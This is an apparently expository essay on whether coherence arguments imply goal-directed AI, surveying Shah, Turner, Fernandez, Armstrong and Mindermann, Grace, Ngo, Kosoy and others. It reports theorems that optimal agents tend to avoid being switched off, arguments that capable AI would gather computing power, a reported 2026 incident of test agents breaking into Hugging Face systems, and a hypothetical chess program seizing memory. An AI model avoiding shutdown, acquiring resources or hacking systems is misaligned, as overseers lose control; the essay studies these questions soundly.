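Both figures assume that the robot knows exactly what each action does and chooses the best available option. The second also assumes that the two rooms have equally many continuations. If entering the left room switched the robot off and ended the run, there would be one history on the left and three on the right, and the probability would be 3/4 again. The second figure also assumes that histories are scored independently. A utility function over histories could instead give the same score to all histories with the same end state, and then the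 first calculation would apply.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of rearranging its values among the states, so they don't need to assume that rewards are random. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 4 falls on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Their general theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless run, which depends only on the states where they eventually settle. When one set of possible long-run results contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller, provided that the remaining possibilities don't overlap with either set.

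Being switched off usually leads to a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on leaves many others within reach. So for most rearrangements of any reward function, the best policy avoids being switched off. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual scoring. If the player turns towards a nearby ghost, the game ends on one final screen, while turning the other way leaves thousands of possibilities open.

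Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, later compared utility functions over states with two kinds of utility function over histories. We can make the same comparison by letting the robot make ten button presses instead of one. In the right room the lamp shows the colour of the last button pressed, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of colours. In the left room the robot can press the buttons in as many ways, but it sees only darkness.

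| What we draw a utility for | Possibilities on the left | Possibilities on the right | Chance that right is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| The sequence of observations | 1 | 59,049 | 99.998% |
| The sequence of actions and observations | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

The robot maximises expected utility in all three rows, so we can't predict from that alone which room it will choose. If we also know that its utility depends on observations and not on its own actions, the right room is almost certain under these assumptions. But we can easily lose this prediction. Turner points out that if each observation includes the agent's last action, utility functions over observations can do everything that utility functions over actions and observations can. In this example, that would change the second row into the third.

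Turner concluded that when utility depends on the full history of actions and observations, optimal behaviour tends to look like random twitching. If we draw each history's utility independently, every sequence of ten presses in either room is equally likely to be the best. Shah's robot is typical of maximisers with utility functions chosen this way, even though it seemed a strange example.

Something similar seems to happen in chess. One of Turner's readers recalled an experiment in which a chess program gave every position a random score, and versions that looked further ahead still beat versions that looked less far. They tended to choose moves that kept more moves open later, because the position with the highest random score is more likely to be among the many that can follow such a move. The reader gave no source for the experiment, but the explanation matches the calculation for the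 two rooms.

These results depend on treating all rearrangements of a reward function as equally important. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers instead try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In 2023 Turner called his comparison of states and histories technically correct but practically irrelevant to making AI safe. He said that real systems don't follow optimal policies, and that the reward function used in training shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about utility functions that a machine uses internally when it plans.

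## Preferring simple utility functions

Restricting utility to states of the world excludes goals such as the musician's, but if states record enough of the past, the restriction excludes nothing. Another reply to Shah is to allow every utility function over histories, but to count one as an explanation of behaviour only if it is shorter than a list of the behaviour. The policy-matching utility function fails this test because writing it down requires writing down the policy.

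### A goal on a grid

Imagine a robot on a grid of 10 by 10 cells that can move up, down, left or right. A table of its behaviour lists one move for each of the 100 cells. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits (each a 0 or a 1), so the table takes 200 bits.

Now suppose the robot always heads for one particular cell by a shortest route. Naming the cell takes 7 bits, because 2⁷ = 128 labels are enough for 100 cells. We also need a planner, a program that finds a shortest route to any given goal and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The same planner works for every goal, so if we already have one, naming the goal saves 193 bits.

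If we also count the planner's length, the saving depends on how much behaviour there is to explain. Suppose the planner takes 500 bits. For one robot on this grid, the goal and the planner together take 507 bits, so the table is shorter. Describing three robots with different goals takes 500 + 3 × 7 = 521 bits, against 600 for three tables. Describing one robot on a grid of 100 by 100 cells takes 514 bits, against 20,000 for a table.

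We can't expect such a saving for an erratic robot whose table we filled in by tossing coins. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible tables but fewer than 2¹⁸⁰ strings of 0s and 1s shorter than 180 bits. So whatever method of description we fix in advance, fewer than one table in a million has a description that saves more than 20 bits.

The erratic robot's policy-matching function consists of its table plus a short instruction to compare. Conversely, anyone who has the function can recover the table by trying all four moves in each cell and noting which one scores 1. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, known as the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Then

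K(π) − c ≤ K(U_π) ≤ K(π) + c

where c is the length of a short conversion program. The policy-matching function is therefore about as long as the policy it copies, whether that policy is erratic or not. The constant utility function is much shorter, but it leaves all four moves tied in every cell, so we would still need 200 bits to say which ones the robot makes.

We could also describe the purposeful robot without mentioning a planner, using the rule "move along the row to column 7, then along the column to row 3". On an open grid, this rule is about as short as naming the goal. If we add walls, the rule needs an exception for each wall in the way, while the planner can work out the detours from a map.

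### Fernandez's account of goal-directed behaviour

Ronny Fernandez, who agrees with Shah that every object maximises some utility function, uses this idea to say when it makes sense to model something as a maximiser. Fernandez says it makes sense if your best way of predicting the thing is to model it as having a particular utility function and particular beliefs, and that the thing then seems goal-directed to you.

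"Best" can mean quickest. You could predict a chess program by working through its code on paper, but it is much easier to ask what you would do if you wanted to win. "Best" can also mean shortest. Fernandez imagines sending someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. One program prints "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the whole world and picks the behaviour that maximises a utility function that is highest for the actual consequences of the twitching. The second program is longer and predicts nothing more, so the robot doesn't count as goal-directed.

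Fernandez accepts that both meanings are relative. What is quickest depends on the observer's abilities and purposes, which are fairly similar across people, and what is shortest depends on the programming language, though changing the language alters lengths by at most a constant. He expects that the best way to predict most systems more intelligent than us will be to model them as maximisers, or something close. If so, we should expect them to gather computing power and protect themselves, since we would do the same in their place.

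Shah replied that this was close to his own idea of goal-directedness and compatible with his argument. But he didn't think it could support the case for AI risk, because the same reasoning would apply to laptops. Many of his relatives have no better way to model a laptop than as something pursuing a goal, yet they shouldn't worry that it will take over the world. The lack of a better model is a fact about the observer, and in Shah's view it should make us less confident about what the machine would do in extreme situations.

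One answer in that discussion was that the definition is also meant to cover mice, which are goal-directed and harmless. On this view, a system is more dangerous when our best model of it is a more powerful optimiser. The version based on length also avoids some of Shah's objection, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on how much its owner knows about computers. But there is no general method for finding shortest programs. Another reader pointed out that to check whether a machine is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out what it does and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then we could probably tell directly whether it was going to deceive us.

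### What computational limits rule out

Krueger thought that Shah's critics could recover most of their argument by considering complexity. A policy over histories that is effectively random is a lookup table, and a table for a long run would be larger than the physical universe, so nobody can build most of the policies to which the construction applies. If the twitching robot acts before it observes, its table needs 7 entries for three steps and 2ⁿ − 1 for n steps. For 300 steps that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

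Shah agreed with the broader point but replied that someone could still build the randomly twitching robot. A tiny program, consisting of a random number generator with a short seed, will produce 300 steps of pointless twitching. Computational limits therefore imply that a real machine's policy has a description much shorter than its table, but not that the description includes a goal.

Krueger wanted a stronger conclusion, that given the physical limits of the real world, general intelligence requires goal-directed behaviour. He cited Yudkowsky's analogy that an agent that behaves as if it understands mathematics, except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5, would be harder to build than one that gets the sum right. Shah thought this was a good reason to expect consistent beliefs, but he considered those quite different from having a goal.

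In a discussion with Ngo, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, accepted the formal point but added that we will expect different actions from an agent if we assume that its utility function and beliefs are simple than if we assume that its policy is simple. Suppose we have watched the grid robot reach its cell many times, and then put a wall in its way. We will expect it to go around the wall if we assume it has a simple goal, but to bump into the wall if we assume it follows the simple rule about rows and columns.

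Demski thought that simple goals and beliefs would predict people's behaviour better in unusual situations where they have time to think. On this reading, the claim that advanced machines maximise utility is an empirical claim that a simple utility function will tend to explain their behaviour. Demski admitted that the usual coherence arguments don't support this claim, though someone might be able to modify them so that they do. He was more confident that much of the debate is really about the assumption of simplicity.

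Ngo objected that utility theory makes rule-based goals look very complicated, even though many people have such goals. Demski replied that a simple policy often describes a realistic agent better than a utility function does, and that he would combine the two kinds of description.

### Agents and devices

Krueger also recommended *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which tries to separate real agents from things that merely fit the construction. The paper compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a utility function together with a planner that picks the best action most of the time and a different one with a small probability ε. The comparison follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain the same object either by its mechanism or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

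Orseau and colleagues use three of Dennett's examples to compare the two explanations. Physics is the simpler explanation of a falling stone, because if we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

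To turn this into a probability, they give each device d and each utility function u a prior weight w, and start with even odds between the two classes. The evidence for each class is the weighted average of the probabilities its members gave to the observed actions:

M_device = Σ_d w_d · P(actions | d)

M_agent = Σ_u w_u · P(actions | u)

P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent)

In the most general version, a description of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). A goal cell on the 10 by 10 grid then has weight 1/128, and an erratic table has weight 1/2²⁰⁰.

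The difficulty with this version is that a device can be any program, including one that contains the planner and the goal. If the planner takes 500 bits, describing an agent as a device never takes more than about 500 extra bits, however much we observe. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also penalises computing time. But if the penalty applies to devices' computation and not to agents' planning, everything may look like an agent, because a utility function can represent any device. To compensate, they propose giving agents less prior weight, for example by giving a utility function of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−2ℓ). For the goal cell, that would be 1/16,384 instead of 1/128. The theory doesn't determine how large this reduction should be.

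Their experiments used a simpler version on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device's move depended on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves gave 24 situations, so there were 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) deterministic devices. There were only four possible agents, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under each class, so a lower number means a better explanation.

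| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

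For the straight path, the difference is 6.85, which makes the odds in favour of an agent about 940 to 1. When the path shows a change of mind, the agent explanation is still more probable, but only because the agents in that test could switch goals. With a fixed goal, the figure is 92.14, and the device explanation is more probable.

The random path is the closest to Shah's robot, and the method classified it as a device with probability 0.92. But neither explanation is good, since giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than both. The device class gets the higher probability because the method allows no third option.

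These experiments also don't test whether a preference for simplicity is enough to reject the policy-matching function, because that function wasn't among the four goals. Avoiding walls wasn't among them either. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say that the system on the wall-following path wants to avoid walls, and that the temptation fades once we see the simple rule behind the path. But the calculation doesn't show how well that goal would have explained the path.

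### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two classes with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. A system can pursue a goal without being perfect at it, so they consider every level of success, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, that policy has the form

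π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | a, s])

where s is the situation and β measures competence. If β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

where n is the number of actions available.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. Cheese has utility 1 and no cheese has utility −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction sets β to log 2, which gives the right move a probability of 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two actions. A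 mouse that always runs from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly.

If we don't know the utility function, we can take a policy's highest score across a class of utility functions. That score depends heavily on which class we choose. The mouse has four deterministic policies available, which score as follows.

| Policy | Utility may depend on getting the cheese | Utility may depend on the cheese's position and the mouse's move |
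|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 |

The class in the second column contains the policy-matching functions, so some utility function in it always predicts a mouse's moves as well as they can be predicted. Every deterministic mouse therefore gets the top score, and the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time still scores 0.19. The score then measures only how far the moves are from random.

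MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid utility functions that "overfit" to a policy. They add that scoring a language model by the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. They solve this by leaving the system's actions out of the variables that utility can depend on, and mention a penalty for complex utility functions only as an alternative. So their measure relies on restricting outcomes, as Ngo's first definition of coherence did. If the state of the world contains a log of the actions, utility functions can overfit again.

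With utility restricted to states, they tested the measure on a windy grid of 4 by 10 cells with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the top. The policies acted at random between 10% and 90% of the time. More random policies scored lower, both for the true reward function and for the best utility function a small neural network could find. In a second experiment, they made the goal region larger. Optimal policies then scored lower for the true reward, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high, because the policies went to the nearest goal cells, which fits a utility function that rewards only those cells. The best-fitting utility function was therefore different from the true reward, for which the policies were optimal.

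*The Veto Variable* (2026) later used the measure in an argument about how machines would respond to human override. It notes that a good fit shows only that behaviour approximately maximises some utility function, not that the agent has a particular one.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They point out that if there is no cheese on the grid, every way of wandering is equally good for getting cheese. This is the constant utility function again, and MacDermott's measure gives it a score of 0, as they concede in a footnote. Their example of a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes is harder to answer, because whether the mouse's choices affect its utility depends on whether we count different routes into the hole as different outcomes.

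Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants it now or later, or whether it just wants to stop being hungry. Its observed moves may fit all of these goals. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They therefore say that such a score describes the fit between a model and a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, which weakens the objection.

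*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the search for a utility function by giving the model a task. It compares how well the model does with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full effort and 0 means random performance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score close to 1 if it does its best. Because the experimenters choose the goal, the policy-matching function is ruled out, but the score measures only how hard a model tries at an assigned task, not what goals it has of its own.

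### Why simplicity doesn't reveal what an agent wants

So far we have held the planner fixed and varied only the utility function. People plan imperfectly, so to learn what they want from what they do, we also have to infer how they plan. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer both.

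They describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes, and turns the reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They assume that an observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even then, every reward function fits the policy when paired with some planner, because a planner can output π whatever its input.

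Suppose a woman walks across a room to a coffee machine by the shortest route. We would say that she wants coffee and plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann list three degenerate pairs that fit her policy equally well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these steps whatever the reward. Her reward function is 0 everywhere.
- She wants to take exactly the steps she takes, and her planner greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This is the policy-matching construction.
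- She hates exactly the steps she takes, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three are about as simple as any explanation can be. Whatever pair (p, R) fits her, we can get her policy from it by running p on R, which adds only a short instruction. And from her policy we can build each degenerate pair with another short instruction. Writing D for a degenerate pair,

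K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ and K(D) ≤ K(π) + c₂

so K(D) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂. No pair that fits can be shorter than a degenerate one by more than a constant.

Every pair also has an opposite. The planner −p does with any reward function what p does with its negative, so if p and R produce her policy, −p and −R do too. Under the second pair, she wants to avoid coffee and is as bad as possible at avoiding it. That pair takes only a few more bits to describe than the ordinary explanation, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what she wants from its opposite.

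The constants are small only if the programming language can express these operations briefly. One could invent a language in which the code for the intended explanation is "0" and the code for every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but how to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

They also argue that the intended pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones, but they call this a conjecture. The intended pair must specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Tversky and another psychologist, Paul Slovic, asked about Allais's gambles, their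 subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy alone doesn't settle such questions, so the explanation we would endorse seems to need extra information.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If we count running time, the greedy planner looks slow, because it has to run the policy once for every available action. But someone could write a planner that recognises a policy-matching function, runs the policy inside it once and outputs the result. Requiring a simple reward function still allows the interpretation in which the woman wants nothing, and requiring a simple planner still allows the other two degenerate pairs. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex excludes all three, but we could then use one degenerate pair in half of the room and another in the other half.

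This result changes what the grid example shows. The policy of the robot that heads for a cell has a short description, because its goal and planner generate the whole table. Its policy-matching function is therefore short too, since we can write it as "give 1 to each move that this planner would make for this goal". A preference for simplicity counts against policy-matching functions for erratic robots, but for a purposeful robot the policy-matching function is about as simple as the ordinary goal once we include the planner in the description.

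For prediction this doesn't matter, since all these pairs give the same policy. Fernandez, Demski, and Orseau and colleagues mainly want to predict behaviour from part of a policy, so they need an assumption about what takes few bits to describe. If a planner takes 500 bits, a purposeful policy has a much lower prior probability than if planners take none, by a factor of up to 2⁵⁰⁰. Demski's different expectations about actions come from this constant difference in description length. The constant stops mattering after enough observations, but it can matter a great deal for a machine that nobody has yet observed. One also has to assume that the machine's beliefs are simple or accurate, because strange beliefs can make almost any policy optimal for a simple goal.

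To help the woman, an assistant needs to know which pair is right, because if it attributed the opposite reward function to her, it would keep her from the coffee. If every reward function remains possible, caution can't protect the assistant from a large shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest shortfall possible. They conclude that it needs what they call normative assumptions, about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

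The way a person reaches a decision may be evidence of what they want. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that almost certainly beats his, although he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, but her action is the same. We might be able to tell the cases apart if we could read her algorithm and see whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's manner, but we would have to know that a variable labelled "cards" really stands for the cards.

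Rajcic and Søgaard tried something similar with artificial networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly. But the test used only raw weights and very simple networks, so it is weak evidence about what researchers could find by working out the algorithm a larger network has learned.

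## The argument from training and selection

Shah agrees that nobody would build a robot that understood the world but twitched anyway, though he doesn't think the axioms imply this. Some of his critics reply that coherence arguments were always about how agents come to exist. Evolution and AI training both favour agents that get results. An agent that valued a wasteful history for its own sake would do badly under either, even though a utility function fits its behaviour perfectly.

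### Yudkowsky's reply to Shah

Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2026 comment under Shah's essay, more than seven years after the essay appeared. People on Twitter were arguing about the essay again, and he asked whether he was missing something or the objection was as bad as it looked.

He started with a money pump in which an agent pays a penny for each trade around a cycle of apples, bananas and cherries. He then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Almost any training environment that scores later results will penalise going round in circles. Natural selection penalises it in organisms too, which in his view is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires.

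Yudkowsky next imagined an objector who says that the agent might have an infinite preference for histories in which it makes those trades, so that no loss could outweigh it. Trained machines could have preferences like that, so the money pump wouldn't show that they behave coherently. He answered that reinforcement learning in an arbitrary environment would "crush out" such preferences, as it would an infinite preference for running in circles and wasting energy.

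Yudkowsky also pointed to an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that the attack worked because training hadn't given the agents arbitrary preferences about each local decision. Such preferences, he said, would have made them too incoherent to hack anything.

The attack suggests that training can produce agents that direct a long series of actions towards a result, but one attack isn't enough to establish whether results are all these agents care about. It doesn't bear on the theorem or the construction, since a policy-matching function can be built for any agent, whether it breaks into a company or just twitches.

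### What scoring removes

Training can rule out most of the robot's 128 policies. Suppose again that a right twitch at the third step breaks a vase, and that the light is equally likely to be on or off at each step. The trainers give the robot a point whenever the vase survives, and keep only the policies with the highest average score. The eight policies that never break the vase remain.

An observer who learns that the robot came through this training can eliminate 120 of the 128 policies, whereas learning only that it maximises expected utility eliminates none. Each of those 120 has its own policy-matching function, but the trainers compared scores and had no reason to look for these functions.

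The eight remaining policies still differ in their first two twitches, which don't affect the score. So training removes only what is wasteful by the trainers' standard, much as Wei Dai's rule merges histories that no optimisation process is likely to distinguish.

Which policies survive also depends on the situations that come up in training. If the light is always on, only one of the robot's four possible third-step choices ever affects its score. Then 64 policies survive, and 56 of them would break the vase after some sequence of observations that never came up. To expect the robot to spare the vase in the dark, we have to assume something about how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, for instance that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones.

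### Byrnes's two claims

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that the case for danger needs two claims. The first is that the machine cares about how the world turns out. The second is that a highly competent machine that cares about this will do alarming things, such as gathering resources. As Byrnes reads him, Shah's point is that you can't leave out the first claim. A machine that wanted to reject all planning and act at random from moment to moment wouldn't become dangerous in the way the argument predicts, however competent it became at satisfying that desire.

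Byrnes agrees that training can supply the missing claim, because developers already reward machines for results. They do this especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides the score, for instance by testing whether a program runs correctly. But this argument depends on what developers will do and what their methods produce, and neither follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

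He strongly expects future powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about results. He mentions arguments based on a race to the bottom among developers, the details of current AI methods and the chance that somebody will be careless. He says that all of these have counter-arguments and that no theorem rules out the alternative. He thinks this gap matters to anyone trying to make AI safe, presumably because a machine that also cared about how it got its results might be safer. He suspects that Yudkowsky, in his earlier writing, assumed without argument that machines would care about results, but says he could be wrong about this.

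Part of the disagreement was about what "coherence arguments" means. Another reader thought the term had always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's point about training, and that the title of Shah's essay had misled people. Byrnes wanted to use the term only for arguments about what follows once an agent has preferences. These usually start from an agent that does as well as it can by its own standards, which might have nothing to do with results. If we instead judge the agent by a measure that depends only on future results, we can derive goal-directed behaviour, but the derivation is partly circular.

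### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace appealed to selection in her 2021 AI Impacts essay, which accepts Shah's logic. Her main complaint was that Shah argued about what coherence logically implies, when what matters is how it changes the probabilities. For example, coherence could make the twitching robot very unlikely without making it impossible.

This complaint isn't enough by itself, because if every agent fits some utility function, learning that this agent does doesn't change any probabilities. Grace therefore added that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not just on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

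She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other decide. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive away.

Her other example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership. It accepts a membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership without morning classes, and could have had the basic one for $5. The program would be coherent if it preferred exactly this series of purchases. But if it really prefers its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer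 to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change.

Grace describes three ways in which such waste could lead to more coherent agents:

- The agent notices the conflict among its preferences and revises them.
- The people or selection processes that produce agents have an incentive to make them more coherent.
- Coherent agents do better in competition with incoherent ones.

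She works out only the first in detail and expects the others to be similar. One of her readers gave a simple example of selection by users, who will keep copying a program that does what they want rather than one that twitches.

Suppose 50 of 100 machines go straight to a charging point and the other 50 wander in circles. Of those that wander, 45 have conflicting preferences about where to go and five just prefer wandering. If the 45 resolve their conflicts by going straight to the charging point, the share of machines that wander falls from 50% to 5%, although both kinds of behaviour remain coherent.

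This assumes that agents resolve their conflicts in an ordinary way. Grace considers a creature that is willing to trade at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one. A trader can sell it a red ball for 15 and buy it back for 10, and the creature loses five blue balls each time. She expects it to settle on a price of, say, 12, at which it would refuse both trades. It is much less likely to develop a taste for one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or an unrelated desire such as riding a dolphin. The creature would then want roughly what it wanted before and waste less, so she expects it to look more goal-directed.

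Some odd preferences would survive. A machine that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days isn't incoherent, so it has no reason of its own to change, but its owner may have one. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your machine then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have got the ball for $2 less.

Grace presents these as plausible guesses. She adds that it isn't clear whether an incoherent creature's own preferences give it reason to reform, or what the right correction would be. A summary that AI Impacts published two weeks later concludes that advanced AI will face some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directed behaviour, provided it is slightly goal-directed to begin with. Shah said the summary looked good to him.

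### Having goals weakly and strongly

Shah and Grace reached this agreement in the discussion of the AI Impacts essay. Shah told Grace that she had mistaken the view he was arguing against. He had meant to deny that a machine must care about things just because it is superintelligent. He thinks the argument for maximising expected utility works if we assume that an agent cares about things, and that those things are probably simple, but then we have assumed goal-directedness from the start.

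Grace responded by distinguishing two senses of having goals. An agent weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues results consistently and effectively, as an expected utility maximiser with ordinary goals would. The argument then has these steps:

1. People will build superintelligent machines.
2. These machines will weakly have goals.
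3. Anything that weakly has goals has a reason to become an expected utility maximiser, and so to have goals strongly.
4. Therefore people will build superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

Shah confirmed that he doubted step 2. He accepted that step 3 made sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect was. Grace pictured goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with a force that pushes agents to become more goal-directed. She thought the force probably doesn't act on agents with no goals, and she couldn't say whether it becomes strong as soon as an agent has weak goals or only when the agent is nearly a perfect maximiser.

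Shah thought it was reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine would care about things, but he didn't find it obvious. He gave the example of expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists. A superintelligent expert system might not care about anything, and he didn't think anyone could have known in advance that such programs would never lead to general intelligence. He also questioned whether GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cared about anything.

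Part of the confusion came from Shah's original title, which used the word "imply". In everyday speech, "imply" often means "make likely". Rob Bensinger, another reader, suggested "entail", and the essay is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, had suggested something like Grace's force in a comment under Shah's essay. He thought that if an AI were partly goal-directed, that part would tend to purge the rest, and he wondered whether someone could prove how small a part would be enough to do this. Shah replied that a proof would need assumptions about the rest of the system.

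A third reader doubted that the tendency existed, because chess programs had become superhuman without trying to shut down other programs to get more computing power. Someone replied with a hypothetical in which AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, does this without knowing that other programs exist. Early in a game, it explores so many possible moves that the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system shuts down other programs to free some up. AlphaZero can then search further and win more often, so training reinforces the behaviour.

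This is a hypothetical case, and its author admitted that the effect might be too faint for some versions of the program to learn. If a program did learn it, training for results would have produced a program that takes resources without any internal representation of taking them. The doubter replied that the story depended on details of memory management. A programmer who knew those details could limit the program's memory, and a theorem about utility maximisers wouldn't have helped.

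### Ngo's health points

Ngo had a different objection to Grace. He thought the argument needed an account of what it means for a real machine to be a coherent expected utility maximiser, more than it needed better estimates of probability. If we define this by behaviour, every agent qualifies. Grace appealed to internal preferences instead, but she suggested that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain results across a range of circumstances, which is again a definition by behaviour.

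Ngo compared utility to health points in video games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about such games, perhaps that having more points is always better, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage. But it doesn't follow that a person has a number of health points. He thought talking about expected utility made people's confusion about goals look like a precise theory.

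Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, used the analogy to make the opposite point. He said it would be a great advance if someone proved that doctors could best decide which patients to treat first by assigning each one health points, even if this relied on an unexplained notion of damage. Ngo agreed that health points might help doctors set priorities, as utilities help economists. But he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximise its health points, because they contain no information about cells or metabolism. He thought that people who design AI with utility functions in mind risk the same mistake.

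We could learn the preferences of the couple in the second car by asking them. With a neural network, we would need a way to distinguish conflicting preferences from a complicated preference that it satisfies perfectly. Until we have one, we can use Grace's account to explain how coherence could matter, but not to predict which machines it will change. Yudkowsky's version is less exposed to this objection, because trainers can penalise wasteful behaviour without knowing what preferences caused it.

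### Kosoy's reading

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, wrote the review accusing Shah of attacking a claim Yudkowsky hadn't made. She reads the theorems as describing how an agent that already has goals should choose. Shah describes them in almost the same way, as accounts of how a goal-directed agent should think.

Kosoy didn't think this told us much. She agreed with Shah that the model is empty without further constraints, and said it improves if we restrict what the reward can depend on. Her own theory of how machines could learn in complex environments barely resembles expected utility maximisation. She concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions for studying goal-directed behaviour.

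Kosoy disagreed more with what she took to be Shah's practical conclusion. Shah suggested that people might avoid some dangers by building systems that fit the formal description of a maximiser but aren't goal-directed. She doubted that such systems would be good enough to defend people against dangerous AI. That might require a machine to make sophisticated long-term plans in the physical world, and she regarded the ability to do so as almost goal-directed by definition.

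Shah replied with the example of Google Maps, which plans routes without trying to acquire anything. A more capable system might likewise find plans for people to carry out. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within a model of the world that its makers gave it. A generally intelligent machine would build its own model, and any sufficiently sophisticated model would show that resources are useful for almost any purpose.

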